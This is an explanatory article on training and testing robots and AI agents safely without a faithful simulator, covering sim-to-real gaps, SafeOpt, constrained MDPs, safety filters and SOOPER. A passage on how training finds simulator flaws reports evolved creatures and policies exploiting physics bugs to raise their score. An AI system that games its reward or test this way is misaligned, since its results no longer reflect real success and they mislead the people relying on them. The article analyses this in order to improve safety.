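# Safe learning and testing when no faithful simulator exists

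## What is missing when no simulator is faithful?

A simulator is a program that imitates another system, such as a robot and its surroundings, a chemical plant, or a web shop with its customers, so that a machine can practise on the imitation before it acts on the real one. Much of modern robotics depends on simulators, as does a good deal of the training of AI agents (language models that act by calling software tools). But many systems are hard to imitate faithfully. Nobody can write a program that reliably reproduces how a damp towel slides off a table edge, how a pump behaves after three years of corrosion, or what an annoyed customer types next. Research on safe learning without a faithful simulator is about how to train machines to act well in these settings, and how to test whether they do, without hurting anyone.

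### A robot arm and a pile of laundry

Suppose a robot arm has to fold a T-shirt. Many times a second, a computer receives an observation made up of camera images and joint angles. The observation doesn't capture the full state of the world, which includes details such as a fold hidden under a sleeve. The computer then sends an action, such as a small turn of the wrist or a command to close the gripper, and the arm and shirt move to a new state. This change of state is called a transition. The policy is the rule that picks an action based on what the arm observes, and is usually a neural network.

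A reward is a number that scores each step, for example 1 when the shirt lies folded and 0 otherwise. The return adds the rewards up, with later ones counting for less, and the expected return of a policy π is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. In reinforcement learning the machine tries actions, receives rewards, and changes its policy so that the expected return goes up.

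Trial and error takes many trials, and an untrained policy acts more or less at random. A robot arm that moves this way for a few hundred thousand attempts will tear shirts, wear out its gears and eventually hit someone who reaches in. So engineers run these attempts in a simulator, which does three jobs that people tend to lump together. It gives the learner a safe place to make mistakes. It supplies training data, often from thousands of simulated robots at once. It also serves as a test, since every policy can be tried on exactly the same crumpled shirt.

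A project may need only some of these. *FabricBench* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator and a set of cloth tasks for a two-armed robot. The team used the simulator to generate 200 demonstrations per task and to test the policies trained to copy them, running each policy 50 times, but did not use it to train policies by trial and error.

A simulator must also meet a stricter standard for testing than for practice. For practice, it may be enough that whatever breaks things in reality also scores badly in the simulator, but for testing, success in the simulator must mean success in reality. Hu and colleagues removed the part of their simulator that passes forces from the cloth back to other objects, then had the robot put a snack bar into a bag and lift the bag. In all 20 runs, the bag rose but the snack bar stayed on the table. A success check that ignored whether the snack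 bar rose with the bag would have passed 18 of those runs.

### The reality gap and the performance gap

People in robotics often say "sim-to-real gap" and mean either of two things. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey, separate them. The reality gap is the difference between the simulator and the real system. Its two main parts concern dynamics and perception:

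$$G_{\text{dyn}}=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{real}}\big[D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot|s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot|s,a)\big)\big]$$

$$G_{\text{perc}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{real}}\big[D\big(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot|s)\,\|\,O_{\text{real}}(\cdot|s)\big)\big]$$

T gives the probabilities of each next state after action a in state s, O gives the probabilities of each observation in state s, and D is some measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The formula averages the difference between what happens next in the simulator and what happens next in reality, over situations that occur in the real system. It does the same for what the sensors would report.

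The performance gap belongs to one particular policy. It is the absolute difference between that policy's expected return in the two worlds:

$$G_{\text{perf}}(\pi)=|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$$

The absolute value hides which world gave the better score. This matters for safety because a policy that does worse in reality than in simulation may cause an accident. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the sign of the difference. Errors run in both directions, and cruder physics can make a test harder. Many cloth simulators fake a grasp by attaching the fabric to the gripper whenever the fingers close near it. When Hu and colleagues replaced their own contact physics with this rule, the same trained policy lifted a piece of silk in 9 of 50 attempts instead of 19, because small flickers in the gripper command kept detaching the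 cloth.

Aljalbout and colleagues define the aim of transfer as finding the policy with the smallest performance gap. But a robot arm that never moves has a gap of zero on a shirt-folding task, because it folds no shirts in simulation or in reality. A small gap is useful only if the policy also does the task.

The real-robot trials in *FabricBench* show that the two gaps are only loosely related. All the policies came from π0.5, a vision-language-action model, meaning a large model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The simulator was the same throughout, and each task was attempted 50 times in simulation and 20 times in reality.

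| Task | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift silk | 98% | 70% | 28 |
| Flatten T-shirt | 82% | 55% | 27 |
| Flatten silk | 86% | 65% | 21 |
| Carry bag | 66% | 50% | 16 |
| Pack snack | 92% | 85% | 7 |
| Fold T-shirt | 36% | 35% | 1 |

The near-perfect agreement in the last row warrants some caution, because seven successes in 20 attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 18% to 57%. The policy also fails about two times in three, both in simulation and in reality. The 28-point gap for silk is too large to attribute to chance. Still, the robot learned nearly everything it could do here from the imperfect simulator. Without the simulated demonstrations, the same pretrained model failed every real trial on every task.

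How can a simulator be wrong and the policy still work? Mostly because many errors never touch a decision. If the simulated shirt has the wrong shade of blue or falls a little too fast, the best place to grip the hem may stay where it was. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) contains an exact version of this thought. Two models of the world are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if they lead to the same updates when a planner revises its estimate of how good each situation is. They may disagree about everything else. The laundry work has a rough practical counterpart: Hu and colleagues varied the simulated fabric's stretch stiffness, bending stiffness and weight between half and double their normal values, and the outcomes of grasping and folding hardly changed. (Flinging a garment open was touchier, mainly about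 air resistance.)

What nobody has is a useful general guarantee. *Generalization Across Observation Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes bounds that tie a policy's loss of performance to the simulator's largest error in rewards and transitions. In the textbook version, suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the simulator gets them exactly right, and that its probability for any event at the next step is never off by more than ε. Then

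$$G_{\text{perf}}(\pi)\le\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With γ = 0.99 and an error of one percentage point per step (ε = 0.01), the bound is 99, while the highest possible return is 100. The bound therefore guarantees almost nothing even for a simulator that is nearly right at every step, because in the worst case small errors can change everything that happens afterward. Actual gaps are often much smaller, but for reasons that depend on the task and policy and can't be seen in the simulator's average accuracy.

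### How training finds the flaws

Training a policy in a simulator reinforces any behavior that raises the score, even when it does so by exploiting an error in the simulator. A policy written by hand encounters such errors only by accident.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects early examples of this problem from researchers who bred virtual creatures by simulated natural selection. One simulator computed motion by Euler's method, which treats speeds as constant during each small time step. This worked well for ordinary movement, but evolution produced creatures that exploited the cases where it didn't. Another program saved processor time by estimating how coarsely it could simulate each body. Creatures shrank to a few cells, which made the program take large time steps, and they exploited the resulting physics errors. A laundry policy could similarly learn to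 drag a shirt with a finger that has sunk into the fabric, which works in some cloth simulators but not with real cloth.

The effect does not even need a bug. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a simulation optimisation bias. Write Ĵ(θ) for the estimated score, in simulation, of a policy with settings θ, and J(θ) for its score under the true distribution of physical conditions. Then

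$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_\theta \hat J(\theta)\big]-\max_\theta \mathbb{E}\big[J(\theta)\big]\ge 0$$

and so the search overestimates on average, even when the simulator's errors are fair, meaning as often too low as too high. A toy case makes it plain. Ten folding policies all succeed half the time in reality. The simulator misjudges each of them by ten points, up or down, on independent coin tosses. Whoever picks the best-looking policy will almost always read 60% on the screen and get 50% on the table. With only two policies to choose from, the average reading is 55%. Training a neural network means choosing among vastly more than ten.

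A small reality gap does little to prevent a policy from exploiting flaws in the simulator, because the gap is an average over situations that occur in the real system. If the simulator is wrong about a contorted position that no real shirt ever reaches, the error adds nothing to that average, but a policy training in the simulator may still end up there. Checking the simulator against months of logs from normal operation therefore tests it where exploitation is least likely.

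### Where the errors come from

In a job like folding, contact is the hardest thing to simulate faithfully. Real surfaces deform under pressure, and they stick, slip and separate. Simulators, as Aljalbout and colleagues explain, replace this with single contact points, simplified friction and springs. A real gripper holds a cloth still as long as the sideways pull stays below the friction limit. Several popular simulators have no true sticking, only a smooth approximation under which any pull causes a slow creep, so cloth hanging from the gripper gradually slides out. Users compensate by raising the friction coefficient, μ. But fabric wrapped around a fingertip resists coming off by a factor of e^(μθ), where θ is the angle of wrap. At half a turn, raising μ from 0.5 to 1.5 increases that factor from about 5 to about 111, so the simulated robot can hold the shirt but can't let go of it.

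A simulator can be wrong about a deformable material in many more ways than about a rigid object. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid block, while the T-shirt in *FabricBench* consists of more than 9,000 linked points, and a real T-shirt has no natural limit on the number of points. For *Benchmarking the Sim-to-Real Gap in Cloth Manipulation* (2023), Blanco-Mulero, Barbany and colleagues used a depth camera to record two robot arms flinging three household rags. They then tuned four widely used physics engines, with hundreds of automatic adjustments each, to match every recording. None matched the fast motion precisely. The remaining error was at least about as large as the difference between two of the rags, so the simulations were in effect too inaccurate to distinguish a chequered cloth from a linen one. The engines matched slow dragging across a table better.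 More recent real-world failures look similar. Those of *Instant-Fold* (2026), a system that learned to fold cloth in simulation, include edges of a stiff garment that stuck out instead of drooping and garments that slid on a slippery table.

Flows of air and water are chaotic, meaning that two flows that start out almost identical soon differ completely. Engineers cannot repeat such a flow exactly, even in reality. Cloth behaves a little like this too. In the rag experiments, the arms followed the same path every time, but the cloth touched the table at slightly different moments.

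The simulator's equations also need numbers, such as the friction of a particular table or the mass of a particular shirt, and the data may not determine them. If a robot pushes a block and measures strong resistance, the block may be heavy, the table may be rough, or both, and several combinations fit the same recording. A value that was right in January may also be wrong by June, because parts change. Gears loosen, motors heat up, and a battery delivers less voltage under load and with age, which weakens the arm just when it moves fastest.

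People are the hardest to simulate. Robot simulators usually represent them as simple figures that follow preset paths and react in a few basic ways. There are no equations of motion that predict where a person will stand after seeing the robot drop a cup.

### What faster computers would and would not fix

More computing power would solve part of the problem, because it allows shorter time steps, which can keep a simulation stable. Hu and colleagues took a recorded movement that a real robot uses to grasp, hold and release a T-shirt, and replayed it 45 times in each of several simulators. One cloth program, at its standard 1,440 time steps per second, blew up numerically in 39 of the 45 runs. At twice as many steps, it blew up in 12. At four times as many, in a shorter check, none of three runs failed.

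Doubling the standard step rate did not make the simulated shirt release correctly. At both rates, it came off the fingers in 0 of 45 runs, because the fingers stayed embedded in the fabric after the gripper opened. A different treatment of contact released it in all 45, with slightly less computation per step than the original program. The simulation needed a better equation. Blanco-Mulero and colleagues had seen the same split in 2023, when going from 10 to 1,000 steps per second drastically improved one engine, MuJoCo, but left two others, Flex and SOFA, about the same.

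More computing power would make some fixes practical. Solvers that treat cloth as a continuous material and prevent it from passing through itself are more accurate but about ten times slower, which is currently too slow for the number of runs that training needs. Faster processors help little with chaos, because they don't improve the starting measurements. Even if those measurements did improve, errors grow exponentially, so each tenfold improvement would extend the forecast by only the same fixed amount. A learner may not need the forecast, though, only a realistic spread of outcomes, which is easier to produce. Unknown masses and frictions require another experiment, such as lifting the block as well as pushing it, and wear requires continued measurement. More computing power allows a richer imitation of people, for instance with a language model that plays the customer, but there is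 no law of behaviour for the imitation to converge to.

Simulated cloth is more useful for training than its reputation suggests. In *FoldNet++*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained T-shirt folding and unfolding purely on synthetic data and report over 90% success in unfamiliar real settings. *SimWeaver* (2026), by several of the people behind *FabricBench*, averaged 91.3% over five real fabric and bag tasks, with 23 trials each, after training on simulated demonstrations. The garment unfolder in *RotateIt! Fast and Reliable Single-Arm Garment Unfolding via Online-Adaptive Dynamic Rotation* (2026) lost only about three points between simulated and real garments. Whether a faithful simulator exists depends on the task and can change over time. T-shirts may have one before long, but human behavior probably won't.

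### The same four mismatches in software

An AI agent that books flights or edits files also faces this problem. Software, unlike cloth, can be copied exactly, but a test bench copies only the part its builders control. It leaves out users, other companies' servers, network delays and recent updates. Liu and colleagues argue that the resulting failures are the same problem that robotics has long faced, and they sort them by the parts of the decision problem: observation, action, transition and reward. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) supply many of the concrete cases in *AgentRobustBench*, and they traced each one to a bug report or a published study.

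- Observation: the agent practised on English requests, and a user writes in Chinese. The agent understands the request, picks the right tool, and then fills in a value in Chinese where the tool accepts only English. On one set of tasks that Liu and colleagues cite, the error rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 13.5% to 28.5% with the change of language, and that of the open model Qwen3-Next-80B from 5.5% to 46.5%. Both models have since aged, so the size of the effect may have changed. Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, point out that standard scores for tool calling do not capture the mistake.
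- Action: in training, every tool has its own name. In one bug report, two servers each offered a tool with the same name, and OpenAI's software kit for building agents froze.
- Transition: a simulated tool answers at once. LangChain, a widely used library for agents, set no time limit on requests by default, so an agent whose tool answered slowly could hang forever.
- Reward: the benchmark pays for a correct answer, while in real use each call also costs time and money. When Zhou and colleagues added decoy tools with names ending in "_Fast" or "_Budget", models picked them for the name, although the description listed a higher cost.

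The four categories overlap. A tool's name and price reach the agent as text, so on a strict reading the decoys belong under observation. This overlap complicates comparisons between results. Zhou and colleagues found that noisy observations did the least damage of the four, whereas *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) found disturbed tool outputs and observations to be the main bottleneck. At least part of the conflict comes from how failures are classified, since a garbled reply from a tool counts as a transition failure in one scheme and as an observation failure in the other. The categories work better as a checklist for building a test bench than as a theory of which failures are worst. *AndroidReality* (2026) uses them as a checklist for testing agents that operate a phone, keeping the original tasks and success checks while disturbing the states, actions and transitions in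 between.

### Three ways to go on without one

Researchers who lack a faithful simulator have three broad approaches, and each rests on an assumption that can fail. Cautious exploration lets the learner practise on the real system while keeping harm within a limit. It is usually formalised as a constrained Markov decision process. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) states this as maximising the expected return J(π) while the expected cost J_c(π), a measure of harm, stays below a budget d. The approach assumes that someone can define harm beforehand, measure it in time, and supply a starting policy that is already safe enough to switch on. Learning from human demonstrations replaces most of the trial and error with recordings of people who know how to do the task. It assumes that such people exist, and that the situations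 in their recordings resemble those the policy will encounter, including those that result from its own mistakes. The third approach is to train in a simulator known to be wrong, accepting its errors for the sake of easy practice. It assumes that those errors either don't change which action is better, or stay within a range that the designers can guess and prepare the policy for.

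## How can a learner explore the real system without causing harm?

Cautious exploration is easiest to understand with a machine that already works, but badly. A drone that has to hover over a mark needs a controller, a small program that turns position and speed into commands. Someone has to choose a few numbers in the program, such as how hard the drone tilts back when it drifts and how hard it brakes. With the wrong numbers, the drone wanders off or swings back and forth until it crashes. When no model of the drone is good enough to calculate the numbers, engineers tune them by hand on the real drone.

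Bayesian optimisation automates this tuning. After each trial, it fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses the model to pick the next trial, so it needs few trials. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 studies that used it on real hardware. The plain method is risky because the most informative trial is often far from everything tried before, where a machine is also most likely to fail. SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, restricts the method to settings that the evidence so far indicates are safe.

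### SafeOpt, step by step

1. Engineers supply at least one setting that they know is safe, and a threshold J_min. A setting a counts as safe if its performance J(a) reaches the threshold.
2. The algorithm fits a Gaussian process to the trials. This is a statistical model that gives, for every setting, a best estimate μ(a) and a standard deviation σ(a). It assumes that neighbouring settings perform alike, and a formula called the kernel fixes how alike. The standard deviation is small near settings already tried and grows with distance from them.
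3. From these it computes a lower and an upper confidence bound, with a factor β that sets how cautious the bounds are:

$$l(a)=\mu(a)-\beta\,\sigma(a),\qquad u(a)=\mu(a)+\beta\,\sigma(a)$$

4. The safe set consists of all settings whose lower bound l(a) is at least J_min.
5. Within the safe set, the algorithm looks for maximisers and expanders. A maximiser could still be the best setting, because its upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound. An expander could enlarge the safe set: if its trial came out at the upper bound, at least one more setting would qualify as safe.
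6. It tries the maximiser or expander with the widest gap between its bounds, adds the result to the data, and goes back to step 2. When it stops, it returns the setting with the highest lower bound.

Without expanders, the algorithm could settle on the best setting near its starting point and never find a better one beyond a range of mediocre settings.

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) tested a modified version of the SafeOpt algorithm on a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. In each five-second trial, the drone had to move one metre. The algorithm tuned two controller parameters, choosing from a grid of 10,000 combinations that deliberately included some certain to crash the drone. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have started with an unstable combination. SafeOpt started with a stable controller that flew poorly, tried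 similar settings for the first few trials, then explored more widely, and finally concentrated on the best region. In 30 flights, it never tried a setting that performed below the safety threshold, and the final controller was fast and smooth.

In that experiment, harm meant flying badly. The threshold applied to the same score that the algorithm was maximising, which works for a drone because an unstable one scores very poorly over five seconds. However, a setting that flew well while overheating a motor would have passed. The method can include separate limits for such problems if someone anticipates them.

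### How the safe set grows

The original SafeOpt worked out its safe set from a limit on how steeply performance can change, known as a Lipschitz bound. Anyone can do this version by hand. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) states the rule for states of a system, and it works the same way for settings: a new setting a is safe if some tried setting a′ satisfies

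$$l(a')-L\,|a-a'|\ge J_{\min}$$

where L is the steepest possible slope.

Suppose a machine has one knob, and its performance must not fall below 0. Performance changes by at most 2 per unit of the knob, and measurements are never off by more than 0.1. At setting 0 the engineers measure 1.0, so true performance there is at least 0.9. The knob would have to move at least 0.9 / 2 = 0.45 for performance to fall to 0. Every setting between −0.45 and 0.45 is therefore safe, although the engineers have tested only setting 0.

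The learner now tries the right-hand edge. Suppose performance actually falls by 1 per unit, half as steeply as the bound allows, and the measurement errors happen to be zero. The learner doesn't know this, so it keeps subtracting 0.1.

| Setting tried | Measured | True value is at least | Safe up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.450 |
| 0.450 | 0.550 | 0.450 | 0.675 |
| 0.675 | 0.325 | 0.225 | 0.788 |
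| 0.788 | 0.213 | 0.113 | 0.844 |

Each step is half as long as the one before, so the learner gets closer and closer to 0.9 but never passes it. Performance stays above zero as far as 1.0, but noise keeps the learner from exploring the last tenth. The learner also can't jump over settings where performance is below zero. If performance dips below zero just past 1.0 and then climbs to 5 at setting 4, the learner will never find out.

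The safety proof is a short induction. The starting settings are safe by assumption. If every setting certified so far is safe, the learner has tried only safe settings, and the slope bound guarantees that any setting it certifies next is safe too. The proof depends on the assumptions about the starting settings, the slope and the noise.

Now suppose the true slope is 4. Performance crosses zero at 0.25, but the calculation still certifies every setting up to 0.45 as safe, and a trial at 0.45 gives −0.8. The first measurement does not reveal this, but a more cautious trial at 0.2 would have. It would have read about 0.2, a drop of 0.8 over a distance of 0.2, which implies a slope of at least 3 even with the worst noise in both readings. However, SafeOpt tends to test on the boundary of the safe set because, as Berkenkamp and colleagues explain, the most uncertain settings usually lie there.

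Assuming a steeper slope for safety slows exploration. With L = 4, the first safe stretch shrinks to 0.225, and with L = 40, to about 0.02. The bound must also hold at the steepest point on the whole curve, which for a controller is often the edge of instability, so one steep drop far away can slow every step near the start.

### The objection to SafeOpt

Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped the slope bound, since it was one more number to guess, and read the safe set straight off the Gaussian process with β fixed at 2. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, object to this practice. The proofs require a β large enough that, with a stated probability, the true curve stays between the bounds at every setting and after every trial. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a standard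 formula for it, which for a single unknown curve reads

$$\beta_n=B+\sqrt{2\left(\Gamma_n+1+\ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}\right)}$$

Here δ is the permitted probability of failure, Γ_n measures how much n trials could reveal about the curve, and B is an upper limit on the curve's norm, explained below. With δ = 0.05 and Γ_n = 5, the formula gives B plus about 4.2, so a β of 2 is too small even if B is zero.

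Fiedler and colleagues knew of no earlier implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that used a proved β. Implementations usually set β to 2 or some other constant, which removes the guarantee. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) reports the same practice for most algorithms of this kind. In simulations by Fiedler and colleagues, the true curve went outside these rule-of-thumb bounds even in fairly benign cases. A sharper formula fixes this half of the problem. Its bounds are only slightly wider than the usual ones, and SafeOpt stayed safe with them in the team's tests, provided that B was right.

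B is the harder of the two to set. The norm is a single number that measures, relative to the kernel, how large and how wiggly the performance curve is. An engineer who knows the drone can say roughly how much a small change in a gain could matter, but no data sheet shows that the norm is below 7 rather than below 70. Fiedler and colleagues argue that no established engineering knowledge currently leads to such a limit. In their simulations, runs with too small a B violated safety significantly. Some responses to this problem, including *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026), estimate the norm from samples. But a finite number of samples can't exclude a narrow dip between them without a further assumption about the curve, and on a real machine each sample is itself a trial that has to be safe.

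Fiedler and colleagues prefer to avoid the norm. Their algorithm, LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation), computes the safe set from only a slope bound and a noise bound, just as in the knob example. The Gaussian process only determines which safe setting to try next, so a badly chosen β can waste trials but can't cause harm.

LoSBO also requires someone to know L and the largest possible measurement error. Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving L from physics or from a high-fidelity simulation, but the second option doesn't help when no such simulation exists. This still looks like a good trade, because engineers can debate a slope and check it against each new trial, which they can't easily do with a norm in an abstract space of functions. LoSBO did well on synthetic curves, but *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), the longer paper behind the critique, left open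 a proof of how thoroughly LoSBO explores.

### When harm builds up over many actions

SafeOpt can tune only a few parameters at a time, but a shirt-folding policy is a neural network with many more. SafeOpt also treats a whole trial as one measurement of one parameter setting, whereas the harm an action does depends on what came before it and what follows.

For tasks of many steps, researchers mostly use the constrained Markov decision process, with its budget d for the expected cost J_c. Safe exploration demands more than a final policy that meets the budget, namely that every policy used along the way respects the budget:

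$$J_c(\pi_n)\le d\quad\text{for every episode } n$$

Common solvers for constrained problems don't guarantee that the learner stays within its safety limits during training. Primal-dual methods, for instance, penalize the constrained quantity and increase the penalty's weight as long as the policy exceeds the limit. The final policy may well satisfy the limit, but these methods find the right weight by exceeding it during training, which is harmless in a simulator but can cause damage on a robot.

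A budget for expected harm also doesn't limit the harm in any single episode. Suppose the budget allows an average of one unsafe step per episode. A policy that takes one unsafe step in every episode meets it, and so does a policy that takes none in 99 episodes and 100 in the next. The two policies may be equally bad if the risk is a scratched table, but they aren't if the risk is to a person standing next to the robot.

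*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) therefore also treats constraints on the probability that anything goes wrong during an episode. A strict enough budget on average cost guarantees that such a constraint is met, because the chance of at least one unsafe step can't exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. If that number is at most 0.05 per episode, at most 5% of episodes contain any violation. The converse fails, so the budget rules out some policies that satisfy the probability constraint. Mestres and colleagues used a smoothed cost of this sort in their experiments because learning tended to stall when they constrained the probability directly.

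### Safety filters

Another approach, from control engineering, leaves the learning algorithm unchanged and checks each action just before the machine carries it out. The survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes several of these checks, called safety filters.

A control barrier function is a formula h that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge. The filter changes the proposed action as little as possible so that h never falls too fast:

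$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\alpha\,h$$

Suppose a gripper is at height h above a table and its descent speed is limited to αh, where α is 2 per second. It may descend at up to 1 metre per second at a height of 50 cm, but only 10 cm per second at 5 cm. In theory, the gripper never hits the table, whatever the learner proposes.

A predictive filter looks further ahead, using a model of the machine to check whether some backup plan would still keep everything within limits after the proposed action. For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop, so the filter lets it drive on for another moment only if at least 10 metres of clear road will remain afterwards. Reachability methods compute the set of states from which such a backup plan exists, then block any action that would take the machine outside that set.

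If the tyres grip half as well as the model assumes, the car needs 20 metres to stop, and the filter will allow a crash. A filter therefore depends on a model too, but that model can be much less complete than a simulator. The car's filter needs a model of braking, but not of the purpose of the trip. Similarly, nobody can simulate a T-shirt faithfully, but the lengths and joint limits of a robot arm are well known. These are most of what a filter needs to keep the arm from hitting the table, though they don't help prevent it from tearing the shirt.

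Recent filters for robot arms stay within that limit. *X-Safe* (2026) gives probabilistic guarantees against collisions and confirms them on hardware, even when the policy behind the filter is adversarial. But it assumes that the surroundings hardly move, so the guarantee doesn't cover a colleague's hand reaching for a sleeve. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) protects a robot that learns on real hardware by even simpler means, using geometric rules instead of constrained decision processes or elaborate shields.

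Filters can also hinder learning. Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, identified one cause in ATACOM, a safety layer that reshapes actions near a limit. ATACOM shrinks movement away from the limit as much as movement toward it, so a robot that has come close to a limit has difficulty moving away. Their fix checks, for each limit, whether the proposed action would bring the robot closer, and reshapes the action only if it would.

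In simulated air hockey and drone flight, with 15 repetitions each, the robots generally learned faster and performed better by the end. They mostly committed fewer violations or about as many, except in the first rounds of training, when the looser filter allowed more movement. The guarantee assumes a perfect model, but Magliano and colleagues noticed that theirs left out the motors' torques and the low-level controller, so the faster strokes could cause small violations. An unconstrained learner failed to learn the hardest hockey task at all, so knowledge of the limits helped the robot learn that task as well as protecting it.

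### SOOPER: keep enough budget to hand over

A filter prevents single forbidden states but doesn't find a good policy under a budget. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, combine the two aims in an algorithm called SOOPER. It needs a fallback policy, which is cautious and probably mediocre but believed safe. A new policy acts as long as the fallback policy could still take over without exceeding the budget. In symbols, the new policy's action goes ahead at step t only if

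$$c_{<t}+\gamma^t\,Q_c(s_t,a_t)<d$$

The first term is the cost so far. Q_c is a pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost if the machine takes this action and then follows the fallback policy, and γ is the discount factor.

Suppose the budget is 10 and the cost so far is 6. If the pessimistic estimate of the remaining discounted cost is 5, the total would be 11, which exceeds the budget, so the fallback policy takes over. If the estimate is 3, the total would be 9, and the new policy continues.

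SOOPER learns a world model from its own experience. To keep its cost estimates pessimistic, it adds a penalty proportional to the model's uncertainty at every predicted step. An estimated cost of 5, for example, might consist of 2 for expected damage and 3 for uncertainty. After a few more episodes, the model is less uncertain about that situation, so the penalty drops to 1 and the same action is allowed. SOOPER can therefore permit more behaviour as it learns, without explicitly computing a safe set.

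The new policy trains inside the world model, where mistakes cause no harm. Whenever the rule would hand control to the fallback policy, the imagined episode ends, and the learner receives a low estimate of the reward the fallback policy would have collected from there. The learner therefore gets more reward by avoiding the handover when it can safely do better. A bonus for visiting uncertain situations keeps it exploring.

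Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. They also bound the regret, the total reward lost over all episodes compared with the best safe policy. It grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, if one ignores a factor for how hard the system is to learn. A hundred times as many episodes would mean only ten times the total loss, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The proofs rest on these assumptions:

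- Random disturbances follow a bell curve, are independent from step to step, and simply add to the next state. (Wendl and colleagues say that a wider class of noise would do.)
- The dynamics, reward and cost have known limits on their slope.
- The dynamics have a norm below a known B.
- The fallback policy meets the budget under every model that is plausible at the start, and from any state its true expected cost is no higher than that of the best safe policy.

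The third item is the same kind of norm bound that Fiedler and colleagues say engineers can't derive, but it covers the behaviour of an entire robot rather than one performance curve. The last item is stronger than it looks, because the new policy will take the machine to places where the fallback policy has never been, and the fallback policy has to work there too. The theorem also requires that the world model's error bars contain the truth. In the experiments, the error bars came from the disagreement among several neural networks. Wendl and colleagues found this method reliable in practice, but there is no proof that it works.

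The experiments are still encouraging. In five simulated tasks, the fallback policy came from a simulator with the wrong physics, and learning continued in a second simulator that stood in for reality. SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training in all five, and did at least as well on the task as any competing method that also stayed within the budget. It also coped with uniformly distributed errors of up to a quarter of the maximum command, which broke the bell-curve assumption. In a further test, a hand-written fallback rule that simply brakes also kept the cost down, but learning was slower than with a fallback policy that included some knowledge of the task. A learner that began from scratch made no progress in 200 episodes.

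The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that received commands 60 times a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The fallback policy came from a simulator built on textbook physics. Over five repetitions, the car earned roughly twice the fallback policy's reward, and the cost stayed within the budget throughout. The car incurred a cost for leaving the arena and for its kinetic energy when it came too close to a tyre, so a fast collision added more than a gentle bump. The budget therefore limited the average violence of collisions, which is sensible for a toy car but would be a poor safety limit for a car with passengers.

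### One model, many models, and a humanoid

Vignola and colleagues, some of whom also worked on SOOPER, replace the penalty for uncertainty with a check against many possible models. Their algorithm, SBSRL, samples models of the dynamics that are consistent with what is known so far, and accepts a policy only if the predicted cost stays below the budget by a small margin in every one of them. Instead of a permanent exploration bonus, SBSRL sets a minimum for how much information each episode could yield, so the learner departs from the most rewarding policy only when that policy would be too uninformative.

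The proof needs enough samples that one of them lies close to reality. The required number M is

$$M\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln\!\left(1-e^{-k\left(B^2/2+\varphi\right)}\right)}$$

where k is the number of state variables and φ grows as one asks for a closer match. Put in B = 3, φ = 5 and δ = 0.05. One state variable then needs about 40,000 models, and four need about 10^17. Vignola and colleagues grant that the bound can be large and report that far fewer models suffice in practice. On a similar race car, where each observation had 45 numbers, they used an ensemble of neural networks. The car improved on its starting policy and stayed within the budget over three repetitions. A version that checked only the average prediction incurred higher costs, and in two simulated tasks that version broke the limit. That comparison is the most useful part of the evidence, because it shows what ignoring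 uncertainty costs. The theorem plays little part in it.

Mestres and colleagues worked with a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone. Their method changes the policy as close as possible to the direction that most improves reward, without pushing the estimated amount of unsafe behavior over its limit. They prove that, with high probability, violations during training stay below a bound that depends on errors in the estimates. The humanoid learned to squat and crawl within height limits that a standard learning method violated, and the drone avoided moving obstacles.

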